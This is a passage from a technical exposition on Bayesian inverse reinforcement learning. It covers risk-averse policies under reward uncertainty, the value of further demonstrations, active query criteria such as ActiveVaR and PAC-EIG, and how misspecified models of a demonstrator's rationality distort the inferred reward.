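In these grids, rewards differ by at most 1 per step and γ = 0.9, so no policy's regret can exceed 10. The older guarantee gave no information beyond that limit, and it would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound from one. The new bound was at least as large as the true regret in 98% of trials.

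The bound also ranked three driving policies correctly after one safe demonstration. It was 0.85 for a policy that avoided collisions, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case bound based on feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane while the demonstrator changed lanes at random. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to decide which demonstrations to request.

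The 95% confidence covers only sampling error and assumes the posterior is right. When the simulated demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the learner set β to 50, treating her as almost perfect, the bound often fell below the true regret. With β between 1 and 10, the bound was highly accurate.

### Does the harm belong in the reward?

A risk-neutral Bayesian would say that the marsh example has the wrong numbers. The reward is meant to measure how much the demonstrator cares about each outcome. If the marsh could destroy the robot, the bad case should be worth something like −1,000. The average is then −494.5, so the posterior-mean policy goes around the marsh. If −10 is correct, avoiding the marsh gives up 0.5 on average with no benefit in return.

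Stuart Armstrong defends a similar position in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises it hard. Armstrong argues that some behaviour that looks like an example of this is optimal given the learner's beliefs, and that it worries us because we left something we know about our preferences out of the reward functions.

Diminishing returns can justify giving up some average reward to avoid a disaster. Suppose a learner has ten turns and picks A or B on each. One option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the probability that A is the rewarding one is 0.6. Always picking A gives an average total of 6, while splitting the turns equally guarantees 5. But if the demonstrator's satisfaction is the square root of the total, always picking A gives an average satisfaction of 0.6 × √10 ≈ 1.9, and splitting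 gives √5 ≈ 2.2. The learner should therefore hedge, even without an extra rule for caution.

The posterior may still be wrong, because the learner has no evidence about the marsh and takes both the possible rewards and their probabilities from its prior. CVaR gives some protection against wrong probabilities because it equals the average reward under the most pessimistic belief that multiplies the probability of any reward by at most 1/(1 − α). Suppose the marsh has a 50% chance of being bad, but the learner thinks the chance is 5%, which makes crossing worth 9.95 on average under its belief. At α = 0.9, the factor is 10, which raises the 5% to 50%, so the CVaR is 0.5, the average under the true probabilities.

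*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reaches a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements. A Bayesian derivation and a worst-case derivation lead to the same adjusted reward. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious version is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\kappa},$$

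where κ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With κ = 1, a response with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 scores 0, so it ranks below one that is certain to score 0.5.

The critic's doubts apply to cautious methods too, because these methods depend on the part of the posterior that is hardest to estimate. In the factory test, the worst 1% of 2,000 samples was only 20 rewards. If the posterior gives a disaster zero probability, multiplying by any factor leaves it at zero. Brown and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee safety.

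### What caution costs

Bajgar and colleagues measured the cost on their 100 random grids by comparing each method's posterior-mean policy with the policy that maximised CVaR over the worst 10% of cases. Returns are on the earlier scale, where 100 is optimal under the true reward. The averages in the first two columns use ValueWalk's posterior:

| Policy | Average return | Average of the worst 10% | Return under the true reward |
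|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, posterior mean | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL, posterior mean | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With ValueWalk's samples, the cautious policy lowered average return by 4.4 points and improved the worst cases by 2.2. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, it lowered average return by 16.8 points and improved the worst cases by only 0.7. Both improvements are smaller than the standard errors. Bajgar and colleagues think QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in the tail than at the mean, which would explain why its cautious policy lost so much average return for so little improvement in the worst cases.

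How much return a learner gives up by being cautious also depends on whether the risks are connected. Suppose it faces 10,000 patches of unfamiliar ground, each independently worth +11 or −10 with equal probability. Crossing them all earns about 5,000 on average, and an average of about 2,800 in the worst 5% of cases. A learner that maximises the CVaR of its total return should therefore cross them all, but one that assumes the worst at every step crosses none and earns 0. If the patches are all the same kind of ground, they are all good or all bad, and crossing them loses 100,000 half the time. A posterior-mean learner can ignore this difference because the average is 5,000 either way, but a cautious learner has to model it correctly.

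A learner that is too cautious does almost nothing. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect it will need to ask the designer about what it finds.

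## What should the learner do if it can choose what it is shown or keep learning?

A robot that avoids a pot of gold because it has never seen one could ask about it instead. The robot can't use the posterior-mean theorem to decide whether asking is worthwhile, because the theorem assumes that the learner will get no more evidence.

Suppose the learner acts in two rounds, and θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In each round it can make item A, which earns 10θ, item B, which earns 10(1 − θ), or a safe item, which always earns 6. The demonstrator keeps an item she values and throws away one she doesn't, so the learner finds out θ as soon as it makes A or B. It learns nothing about θ from making the safe item.

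At the mean, θ = 0.5, A and B earn 5 each, so a learner following the posterior-mean policy makes the safe item. Its belief doesn't change, so it makes the safe item again in the second round and earns 12 in total. A learner that makes A first earns 5 on average, finds out which item she values, and then earns 10 for certain, for an average total of 15.

The theorem fails because its proof needs the learner's visit counts to be the same for every candidate reward. A learner that tries A first makes A again if θ is 1, but switches to B if θ is 0. Under the average reward, this strategy would be worth 5 + 5 = 10 instead of 15. With only one round left, the safe item is the best choice and the theorem applies again.

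### Planning over beliefs

When the demonstrator's policy is fixed, the learner's full problem is a POMDP, in which the hidden part of the state is θ. The standard way to solve one is to treat the learner's belief b, its current probability distribution over θ, as part of the state. The best achievable value then satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a}\Big(\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(s,a,\theta) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',b')\big]\Big),$$

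where b′ is the belief after the learner has seen what the demonstrator does next. The first term is the average reward. The second includes the benefit of a sharper belief. If nothing can change the learner's belief, b′ is always equal to b, and this is the ordinary equation for an MDP with the average reward, which gives the posterior-mean policy.

Evidence that the learner can get without giving up reward can't make it worse off on average, because the learner can always ignore that evidence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) calls this a classic theorem of single-agent decision making, and it applies here because the demonstrator's policy is fixed, so only the learner is making decisions. But the learner often has to give up reward to get evidence. In the two-round example, it gives up 1 in the first round to gain 4 in the second.

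Even evidence that arrives by itself can change what the learner should do in the meantime. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a learner that will be told the true reward function after t steps. Until then, it should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^*_\theta(s_t)\big]\Big],$$

where R̄ is the average reward and V*_θ(s) is what the learner can earn from s once it knows θ. The second term rewards the learner for keeping its options open. The robot in the kitchen example should therefore stay if it will soon hear the answer, because it can't come back from the hall.

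### Steering the demonstrator

The learner can also use its own turns in the learning phase to affect what the demonstrator shows it. In the earlier example, the demonstrator always picked the place that was both red and warm, so the learner could not tell whether she cared more about colour or warmth. If the learner can lock that place for one turn, she has to choose between a place that is only red and one that is only warm. She picks red if θ is above 0.5. If the learner later faces the same choice alone, it can copy her and earn 0.75 on average instead of 0.5.

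Locking the door lowers her average reward on that turn from 1 to 0.75. Without discounting, the lock is therefore worth using if the learner will have to make the choice more than once. Her policy is still fixed, since she takes the best place available whatever the learner does. The learner's full best response is to weigh the information from this kind of intervention against the reward it loses during the learning phase, and then follow the posterior-mean policy once the evidence stops.

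### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies an assistant with no separate learning phase. At the start of each episode, a person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a folder to open or a dish to cook. She and the assistant then take turns acting, and both earn the same reward. The assistant sees the state and her actions but not her goal. Her policy gives the probability of each action for every state and goal, and it doesn't have to be a good one. Fern and colleagues call this problem a hidden-goal MDP.

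Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the transitions are certain. No known algorithm solves every large problem of that kind in reasonable time. The problem is this hard even though the goal doesn't change during an episode and each of the person's actions can give evidence about it, which makes it look much easier than a general POMDP. However, the cases that make it hard are contrived, in that the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

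They therefore looked at an easier version, in which the assistant offers help with one action before each of the person's moves. She accepts if the action suits her goal, which earns a bonus of 1, and otherwise carries on without penalty. If the assistant always offers the action most likely to suit her, its expected regret, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the probability distribution over goals.

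This works because each refusal rules out every goal that the offered action suited. The goals that remain must suit the action she took instead, and together they were no more probable than the ones ruled out, so each refusal removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, she can refuse at most nine offers, however long the task is. The assistant doesn't need to plan ahead because a wrong offer carries no penalty and still gives it evidence.

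Fern and colleagues tested assistants of this kind with people in two game-like environments and on finding a folder on a computer. The assistants substantially reduced the users' work in all three.

Apprenticeship learning, like other kinds of reward learning, separates learning from acting, while an assistant can learn as it helps. Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2020. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits them with the point that such an assistant can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its decisions. If the cupboard contains only staples, for example, it doesn't need to find out whether someone prefers paperclips. Shah and colleagues also found that neural networks trained on assistance games learned strategies for seeking information and answering questions.

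Assistance is harder to compute, though. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues name two obstacles to using it in complex environments. Planning under uncertainty quickly becomes intractable, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave. A learner with a separate learning phase also needs a model of the demonstrator, but it only has to solve one ordinary planning problem at the end.

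### How much is another demonstration worth?

If the learner has one task left to do alone, perfect knowledge of θ would raise its expected reward by the Bayesian regret of the posterior-mean policy, and further evidence cannot raise it by more.

In the office-supplies game, a learner that knew θ would earn 67.8 on average and one with no evidence would earn 50, so perfect information is worth 17.8. A single demonstration is worth 17.5, which leaves the Bayesian regret of 0.28 given earlier.

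A learner that can ask for demonstrations would ideally ask for the one that lowers its Bayesian regret the most. Bajgar and colleagues, in their work on PAC apprenticeship learning, explain that this is impractical because, for every possible question, the learner would have to go through the possible rewards and answers and compute a new posterior and policy each time. Researchers therefore use criteria that take less computation.

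### Which state should the learner ask about?

In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner picks a state and the demonstrator shows what she would do there. Lopes, Melo and Montesano introduced the idea in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009). They didn't want the learner to ask wherever it was unsure of the reward, because that uncertainty may not matter. If a state has only one action, for example, the demonstrator will take it whatever her reward is.

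They instead measured uncertainty about her policy. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal intervals, and let μ_sa(k) be the posterior probability that her chance of taking action a in state s falls in interval k. The learner asks about the state with the highest average entropy:

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{sa}(k)\log \mu_{sa}(k).$$

Bajgar and colleagues object that a learner can be unsure how often the expert takes an action but sure that it is the best one. Their numerical example doesn't quite work. In one state, the best action is better by either 4 or 6, and with β = 2 the expert takes it more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. With the ten intervals from their experiments, both probabilities fall in the same interval, so the entropy is 0 rather than the 1 bit they report.

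The objection does hold for smaller differences. If the best action is better by 0.5, she takes it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 1.5, she takes it 95% of the time. These probabilities fall in different intervals, so the entropy is 1 bit. The learner would then ask about this state before another state in their example, where the entropy is 0.86 bits but the learner doesn't know which action is best.

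The ActiveVaR algorithm from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead queries the state where the learner's current policy has the highest value at risk, a high quantile of its regret under the posterior. In simulated 8×8 grids, it reduced policy loss faster than the criterion of Lopes and colleagues. In another method, ARC, the demonstrator is shown a run and marks its good and bad parts. When both methods used this kind of feedback, ARC learned more per query than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

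ActiveVaR can query one state when most of the regret comes from a later one. Suppose a first junction has one exit worth +2 and another worth −2, and both lead to a second junction with exits worth +10 and −10. The learner doesn't know which exit is which at either junction. With γ = 0.9, if it chooses wrongly at both, its regret is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first junction and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the learner is equally likely to start at either junction, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right exit at the first junction lowers this to 9.5, while learning it at the second lowers it to 1.

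These methods ask about one state at a time. In a task such as driving, it is more natural for a person to drive for a while than to say what she would do in a series of unrelated snapshots. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a criterion for whole runs in 2023. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action in each state from its posterior, and asks for a run from the starting state s₀ that maximises

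$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau} H(a\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where τ is the predicted run and H(a | s) is the entropy of the predicted action in state s.

This criterion can stop the learner from learning anything. Bajgar and colleagues put a "jail" in a grid, a state where all five actions have the same result and the demonstrator can't leave. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks each action there with equal probability, so the entropy of its action is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, the highest possible. The learner therefore asks about the jail forever and learns nothing from it.

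The entropy of her predicted action adds together two kinds of uncertainty:

$$H(a) = I(a;\theta) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(a\mid\theta)\big].$$

The term I(a; θ) is the expected information gain, the average amount by which her answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about θ. The last term is the randomness that would remain in her choice if the learner knew θ. In the jail, all 2.3 bits are this randomness. If the learner knows that one of two actions is much better but not which one, almost all of the 1 bit is information about θ.

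### PAC-EIG

Bajgar and colleagues built their method, PAC-EIG, on expected information gain. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that, under the learner's posterior, the regret of its policy is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Once the learner knows that lava is bad enough to avoid, it doesn't need to know exactly how bad it is, so the method doesn't measure information about θ itself. Information about the learner's total regret would also be a poor target. In the two-round example, a learner that makes the safe item knows that it loses exactly 4 per round compared with the best item. It has nothing more to learn about its regret, but it could still do much better by finding out which item is best.

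PAC-EIG therefore looks at each action separately. Let π^A be the learner's current policy, which takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. The immediate regret relative to an alternative action a is

$$R^*(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^A(s))\}.$$

The method sorts this into three categories:

$$E_{s,a} = \begin{cases}\text{correct} & \text{if } R^*(s,a) = 0,\\ \text{approximately correct} & \text{if } 0 < R^*(s,a) < \varepsilon(1-\gamma),\\ \text{not correct} & \text{if } R^*(s,a)\ge \varepsilon(1-\gamma).\end{cases}$$

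The threshold contains the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up. A learner that loses less than ε(1 − γ) at every step loses less than ε in total. If E stands for all the categories together and D for the demonstrations so far, the learner asks for a run from the state s₀ that maximises

$$\alpha(s_0) = I(\tau;\,E \mid s_0, D).$$

To estimate this, the learner samples Q-values from its posterior and works out the categories for each sample. It then simulates runs by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with those Q-values and averages log p(τ | E, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀), which measures how much more probable a run is when the categories are known.

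Suppose one of two actions is better by 1, the learner doesn't know which, and β = 2. The demonstrator takes the better one 88% of the time, so her answer gives 0.47 bits of information. If the difference were only 0.1, she would take the better one 55% of the time and her answer would give 0.007 bits. In the jail, every action is certain to be correct, so asking there gives no information.

### Why PAC-EIG doesn't get stuck

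Bajgar and colleagues proved a limit on the number of questions. Their argument has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the PAC condition, there is a state where the learner's action has an immediate regret of at least ε(1 − γ) with probability at least δ/|S|, where |S| is the number of states.
2. The learner's action in that state also has a probability of at least 1/|A| of being optimal, where |A| is the number of actions, because the learner chose the most likely candidate. The demonstrator would behave differently in the two cases, so her answer gives at least a certain amount of information on average.
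3. The learner can only be uncertain about E by a finite amount, so it can't keep gaining information forever.

Dividing the largest possible uncertainty by the smallest gain per question gives the bound on the expected number of questions:

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}.$$

With 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion questions. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight, and in a grid with those settings a version of their method met the PAC condition within 50 questions. The proof does show that, until the learner meets the condition, there is always a useful question to ask.

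The expected number is an average over rewards drawn from the learner's prior, and the proof assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Earlier theoretical work on the number of demonstrations needed for active IRL assumed a perfect demonstrator, whose first action in a state shows which action is best there.

### Results on grids

Bajgar and colleagues compared the criteria on three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. The first was a 6×6 grid with the jail and three types of obstacle whose rewards the learner didn't know. With the criterion of Kweon and colleagues, the learner always asked about the jail. With PAC-EIG, and with a variant called Reward-EIG that maximises information about the reward itself, it reached an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in every instance.

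The second was a 10×10 grid in which every square had its own unknown reward and the learner could start in only two places. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the regret in each state by how often the learner expects to visit it. This is the version that needed only 50 questions, by which point its true regret was zero. Plain PAC-EIG, ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG all did worse, by about the same amount. The advantage therefore came from ignoring squares the learner would rarely visit.

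In the third, an 8×8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. With the criterion of Kweon and colleagues, the learner improved little after about 50 questions, because it kept asking about squares where several actions were almost equally good.

The simulated experts behaved exactly as the learner assumed, so the experiments compare ways of choosing questions but don't test how well the methods would work with real people. The learner also took about five minutes to recompute its posterior after each answer on the 10×10 grid, which could be too slow with a human demonstrator waiting.

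All these criteria also evaluate questions only one step ahead, and none accounts for the demonstrator's time. A learner that solved the full POMDP would plan further ahead and weigh the value of each question against the demonstrator's time.

### When has the learner seen enough?

A value-of-information argument implies that a learner with one task left should stop requesting demonstrations once the penalty for another exceeds the learner's remaining Bayesian regret. After one demonstration in the office-supplies game, it should stop unless the penalty for another is less than 0.28. If the learner will repeat the task many times, it incurs the regret each time, so more demonstrations are worthwhile.

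Other stopping rules set a standard of performance. A learner using PAC-EIG can stop when it meets the PAC condition. ActiveVaR stops when the value at risk is below a chosen threshold in every state. Raw regret is hard to interpret, so *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests dividing it by the optimal value, which lets a person ask for a policy within 5% of the best.

That percentage makes sense only when the optimal value is positive. If every reward is negative, and the best policy is worth −10 and the learner's is worth −15, the percentage is 5/(−10), or −50%. This is below any positive threshold, so the learner would stop at once. Adding 100 to the reward at every step leaves behaviour unchanged but brings the percentage much closer to zero.

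*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests two definitions of having enough demonstrations, both with high-confidence bounds based on value at risk. One limits the normalised regret, and the other requires a percentage improvement over a baseline policy. In a user study, robots reached the performance people asked for without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

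The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the learner has seen the demonstrator make two paperclips and plans to make 90. With 95% confidence, its regret is at most 5.5% of the optimal value, so it meets a 10% limit on regret. But it can't be 95% confident of beating a baseline of 50 of each, because there is an 11% chance that θ is below 5/9, in which case the baseline is better.

More of the same evidence won't help the learner pass the second test, because a perfect demonstrator with these options will make two paperclips every time and the posterior will stay uniform between 0.5 and 1. A learner that waited for 95% confidence would keep asking forever. It would do better to let the demonstrator choose once from the learner's own three batches, because she would choose 50 of each exactly when θ is below 5/9.

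## What if the demonstrator is not the expert the learner assumes?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the learner knows the right rule for how the demonstrator's preferences lead to her actions. If the learner assumes the wrong rule, it computes the wrong posterior, and its policy is a best response to a demonstrator who behaves differently from the real one.

Suppose θ in the office-supplies game is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and its true value is 0.9. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. The learner watches her make two paperclips three times and then, by mistake, two staples. The table compares a learner that knows β with one that overestimates her reliability by assuming β = 6.

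| Assumed β | Probability of her four choices if θ = 0.1 | If θ = 0.5 | If θ = 0.9 | Posterior mean | Batch | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0123 | 0.0171 | 0.73 | 90 paperclips | 81 |
| 6 | about 0 | 0.0123 | 0.00007 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 |

Someone with θ = 0.9 makes two staples about once in 30 rounds if β = 2, but only once in 15,000 if β = 6. The learner that assumes β = 6 therefore takes two staples as strong evidence that she is indifferent, and assigns a probability of 99.5% to θ = 0.5. It calculates a Bayesian regret of only 0.16, but its actual regret is 31.

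Overrating the demonstrator is riskier here than underrating it. The learner could set β ten times too low and still make 90 paperclips, but doubling β from 2 to 4 makes it choose the even split. This is because a high β lets one mistake outweigh several good choices, while a low β keeps the posterior close to the prior.

### Which errors can the learner afford?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models of the demonstrator still lead to a reward with the right optimal policies, assuming the learner has enough data to know the demonstrator's policy exactly. A wrong β is harmless in this sense. If the learner thinks β is three times its true value, it infers rewards a third of their true size, and this rescaling doesn't change how policies rank.

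The Boltzmann model also tolerates much larger errors. The learner treats the logarithm of each action's probability as a measure of its value, so it infers that the demonstrator's most frequent action in a state is the best one there. If this is true in every state, the learner recovers an optimal policy, whatever the pattern of the demonstrator's mistakes.

The office-supplies learner can't rely on this result, because the weights on paperclips and staples must add up to 1. It can't shrink the whole reward to make up for assuming a β that is too high, so it underestimates her preference for paperclips instead. If θ could take any value from 0 to 1, a learner that assumed β = 6 and saw unlimited demonstrations would infer θ = 0.63, which is a third as far from 0.5 as the true value. It would still make 90 paperclips, but if it assumed a β above 14.4, it would make the even split.

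Errors about how far ahead the demonstrator looks are worse. Suppose she can have a snack worth 1 now or a meal worth 2 in five steps. She discounts with γ = 0.8, so the meal is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.66 to her now, and she takes the snack. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 concludes that the meal is worth at most 1 / 0.95⁵ = 1.29 when it arrives. If the learner can later bring her either one immediately, but the extra work for the meal carries a penalty of 0.5, it will bring the snack, although the meal would leave her 0.5 better off after the penalty. Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

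*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that very mild misspecification of the learner's model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if an unmodelled habit lowers how often the demonstrator picks A over B from 51% to 49%, the learner infers that she prefers B.

### Demonstrators with systematic biases

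People also make mistakes that aren't random, such as planning too few steps ahead or overrating their luck. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated such people to see how much a learner could infer from them. They defined eight kinds of irrationality, each with adjustable strength, by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. This equation computes the value of a state from the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. For example, leaving out later rewards makes the simulated person myopic, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic.

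Chan and colleagues' main test used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates. The learner knew exactly how the simulated person was biased and computed the exact posterior from runs of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Its score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

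Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight kinds of bias, each at its best strength, let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Optimism helped most, followed by an exaggerated or diminished sense of control over chance events and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other strengths of these biases made inference worse.

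Biased behaviour can help because it may vary with the reward where rational behaviour doesn't. In a simulated driving task, a rational driver merged between two cars whether or not she cared much about speed. A driver who planned only a few steps ahead overtook the front car by going off the road if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The task had four possible rewards, so a learner that had inferred nothing would have a log loss of log 4 = 1.386:

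| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true reward weights (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

The similarity scores come from a different method, which returns a single estimate of the reward. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner's posterior was almost the same as its prior.

Chan and colleagues also proved that the advantage can be as large as possible. In one family of tasks, the learner can infer nothing about the reward from a rational person's policy but can identify it completely from a Boltzmann-rational person's policy, however many candidate rewards there are. This is because, as an earlier section explained, how often a noisy demonstrator makes an error depends on how much reward she loses by it. The proof assumes the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy,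 but a learner with a finite record of her actions could only estimate how often she takes each one.

The learner can benefit from a demonstrator's bias only if it models that bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every simulated person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, this assumption harmed its inference much more than switching from one bias to another did, and the log loss could be worse than if the learner had kept its prior. In one grid, a myopic person walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The learner assumes she considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

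A learner can have a worse log loss than its prior without having a worse policy. The office-supplies learner that assumed β = 6 had a log loss of 5.2, compared with 1.1 for its prior, but it made the same 50 of each that it would have made without any demonstrations. Log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer, while reward depends only on what the learner does.

The learner's model of the bias needn't be perfect. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that expected a myopic person to discount the future steeply when she actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. The demonstrators were all simulated, so the experiments don't show which biases real demonstrators have.

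### Can the learner work out the biases from behaviour?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a demonstrator's biases from her reward, which rules out the obvious remedy of inferring both from what she does. They describe her by a reward and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy and so contains all her skills and biases. The learner knows her policy and the environment exactly, and has to find the reward and planner that produced the policy.

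Any reward will fit, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the policy the learner saw. In the office-supplies game, these three descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour:

- She prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9) and usually picks what she prefers (β = 2).
- She prefers staples (θ = 0.1) and usually picks what she likes least (β = −2).
- She doesn't care (θ = 0.5) and has a habit of making two paperclips 80% of the time.

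Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can specify her behaviour in all of them. This makes the problem worse than reward ambiguity with a perfect demonstrator, because a suitable set of environments can largely remove that ambiguity.

The learner also can't choose a policy that is safe under every reward. Let M be the largest regret that any policy can have under any possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has a regret of at least M/2 under some reward. The proof is short if the negative of every possible reward is also possible. Suppose that policy π′ has regret M under R. If the learner's policy has a regret below M/2 under R, it beats π′ by more than M/2. Under −R, π′ beats the learner's policy by the same amount, so the learner's regret is more than M/2.

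When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are barely more complex than the policy. One is a reward of zero with a planner that always follows the observed policy. Another is a reward of 1 only for the actions the demonstrator takes, with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.

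A sensible description also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes, so they expect it to be more complex than these descriptions. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second description of the office-supplies demonstrator, takes only a few extra lines of code. A preference for simplicity therefore gives the learner little reason to favor a person's preferences over their opposite.

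Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge gaps in their argument and call their main results about simplicity semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the sensible pair of planner and reward function is the shortest. Nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

One reply is that some biases are a sensible use of limited time and brainpower, so a learner could treat people as optimal within those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. Another reply is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is known, then apply it where the reward is hidden. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, along with a method that assumes people are close to noisily rational. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit was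 very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed this to errors in their neural network's planning.

These replies add an assumption that behaviour alone can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs such assumptions, which they call normative. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of them. The assumption can be quite weak. In the office-supplies game, ruling out negative values of β is enough to exclude the demonstrator who picks what she likes least. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a learner that claims to assume nothing, but a much weaker one if the learner assumes the demonstrator is more often right than wrong.

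### Estimating how reliable the demonstrator is

If the learner assumes that β is positive and limits the size of the reward, it can estimate β from the demonstrations. Suppose the office-supplies learner thinks β = 2 and β = 6 equally likely before it sees the three pairs of paperclips and the pair of staples. The demonstrator's four choices are 2.4 times as probable at β = 2 as at β = 6, so the posterior probability of β = 2 is 70%. Averaged over both values of β, the mean of θ is 0.66, and the learner makes 90 paperclips.

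Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, applied the same idea to people of varying skill, using the "soft" maximum-entropy model. One version computes a posterior over a fixed list of rewards and skill levels. Because nothing on the list may describe the person, another version searches the continuous range of both for the best fit. In their simulations, joint estimation reduced error by about two orders of magnitude on average compared with wrong assumptions about preferences and skill. This doesn't measure the gain over a reasonable guess.

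A demonstrator can also seem unreliable because she cares about something the learner has left out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for this. The robot holds a joint posterior over the reward weights θ and the person's apparent reliability β, with every θ scaled to length 1 so that values of β are comparable. If the most probable β is low for every θ, none of the robot's candidate rewards explains what the person did, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input. If it is sure that β is 0, it keeps its prior over θ.

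In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's rewards covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right reward with a high β. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance the robot's rewards did not include, the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values of β.

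The test can miss an omission. When the people stood in a different place, some of the paths that avoided their bodies also stayed clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the demonstrators were trying to avoid the laptop. The robot also had trouble when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, while the robot's reward favoured dropping to table height at once, so individual demonstrations looked unskilled. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot did infer the right reward.

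Bobu and colleagues also had 12 new participants correct the robot by pushing it while it worked. Estimating β made no significant difference to regret when the robot's reward could represent what they were correcting. When it couldn't, estimating β significantly lowered regret, and participants reported less unintended learning. But they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person meant.

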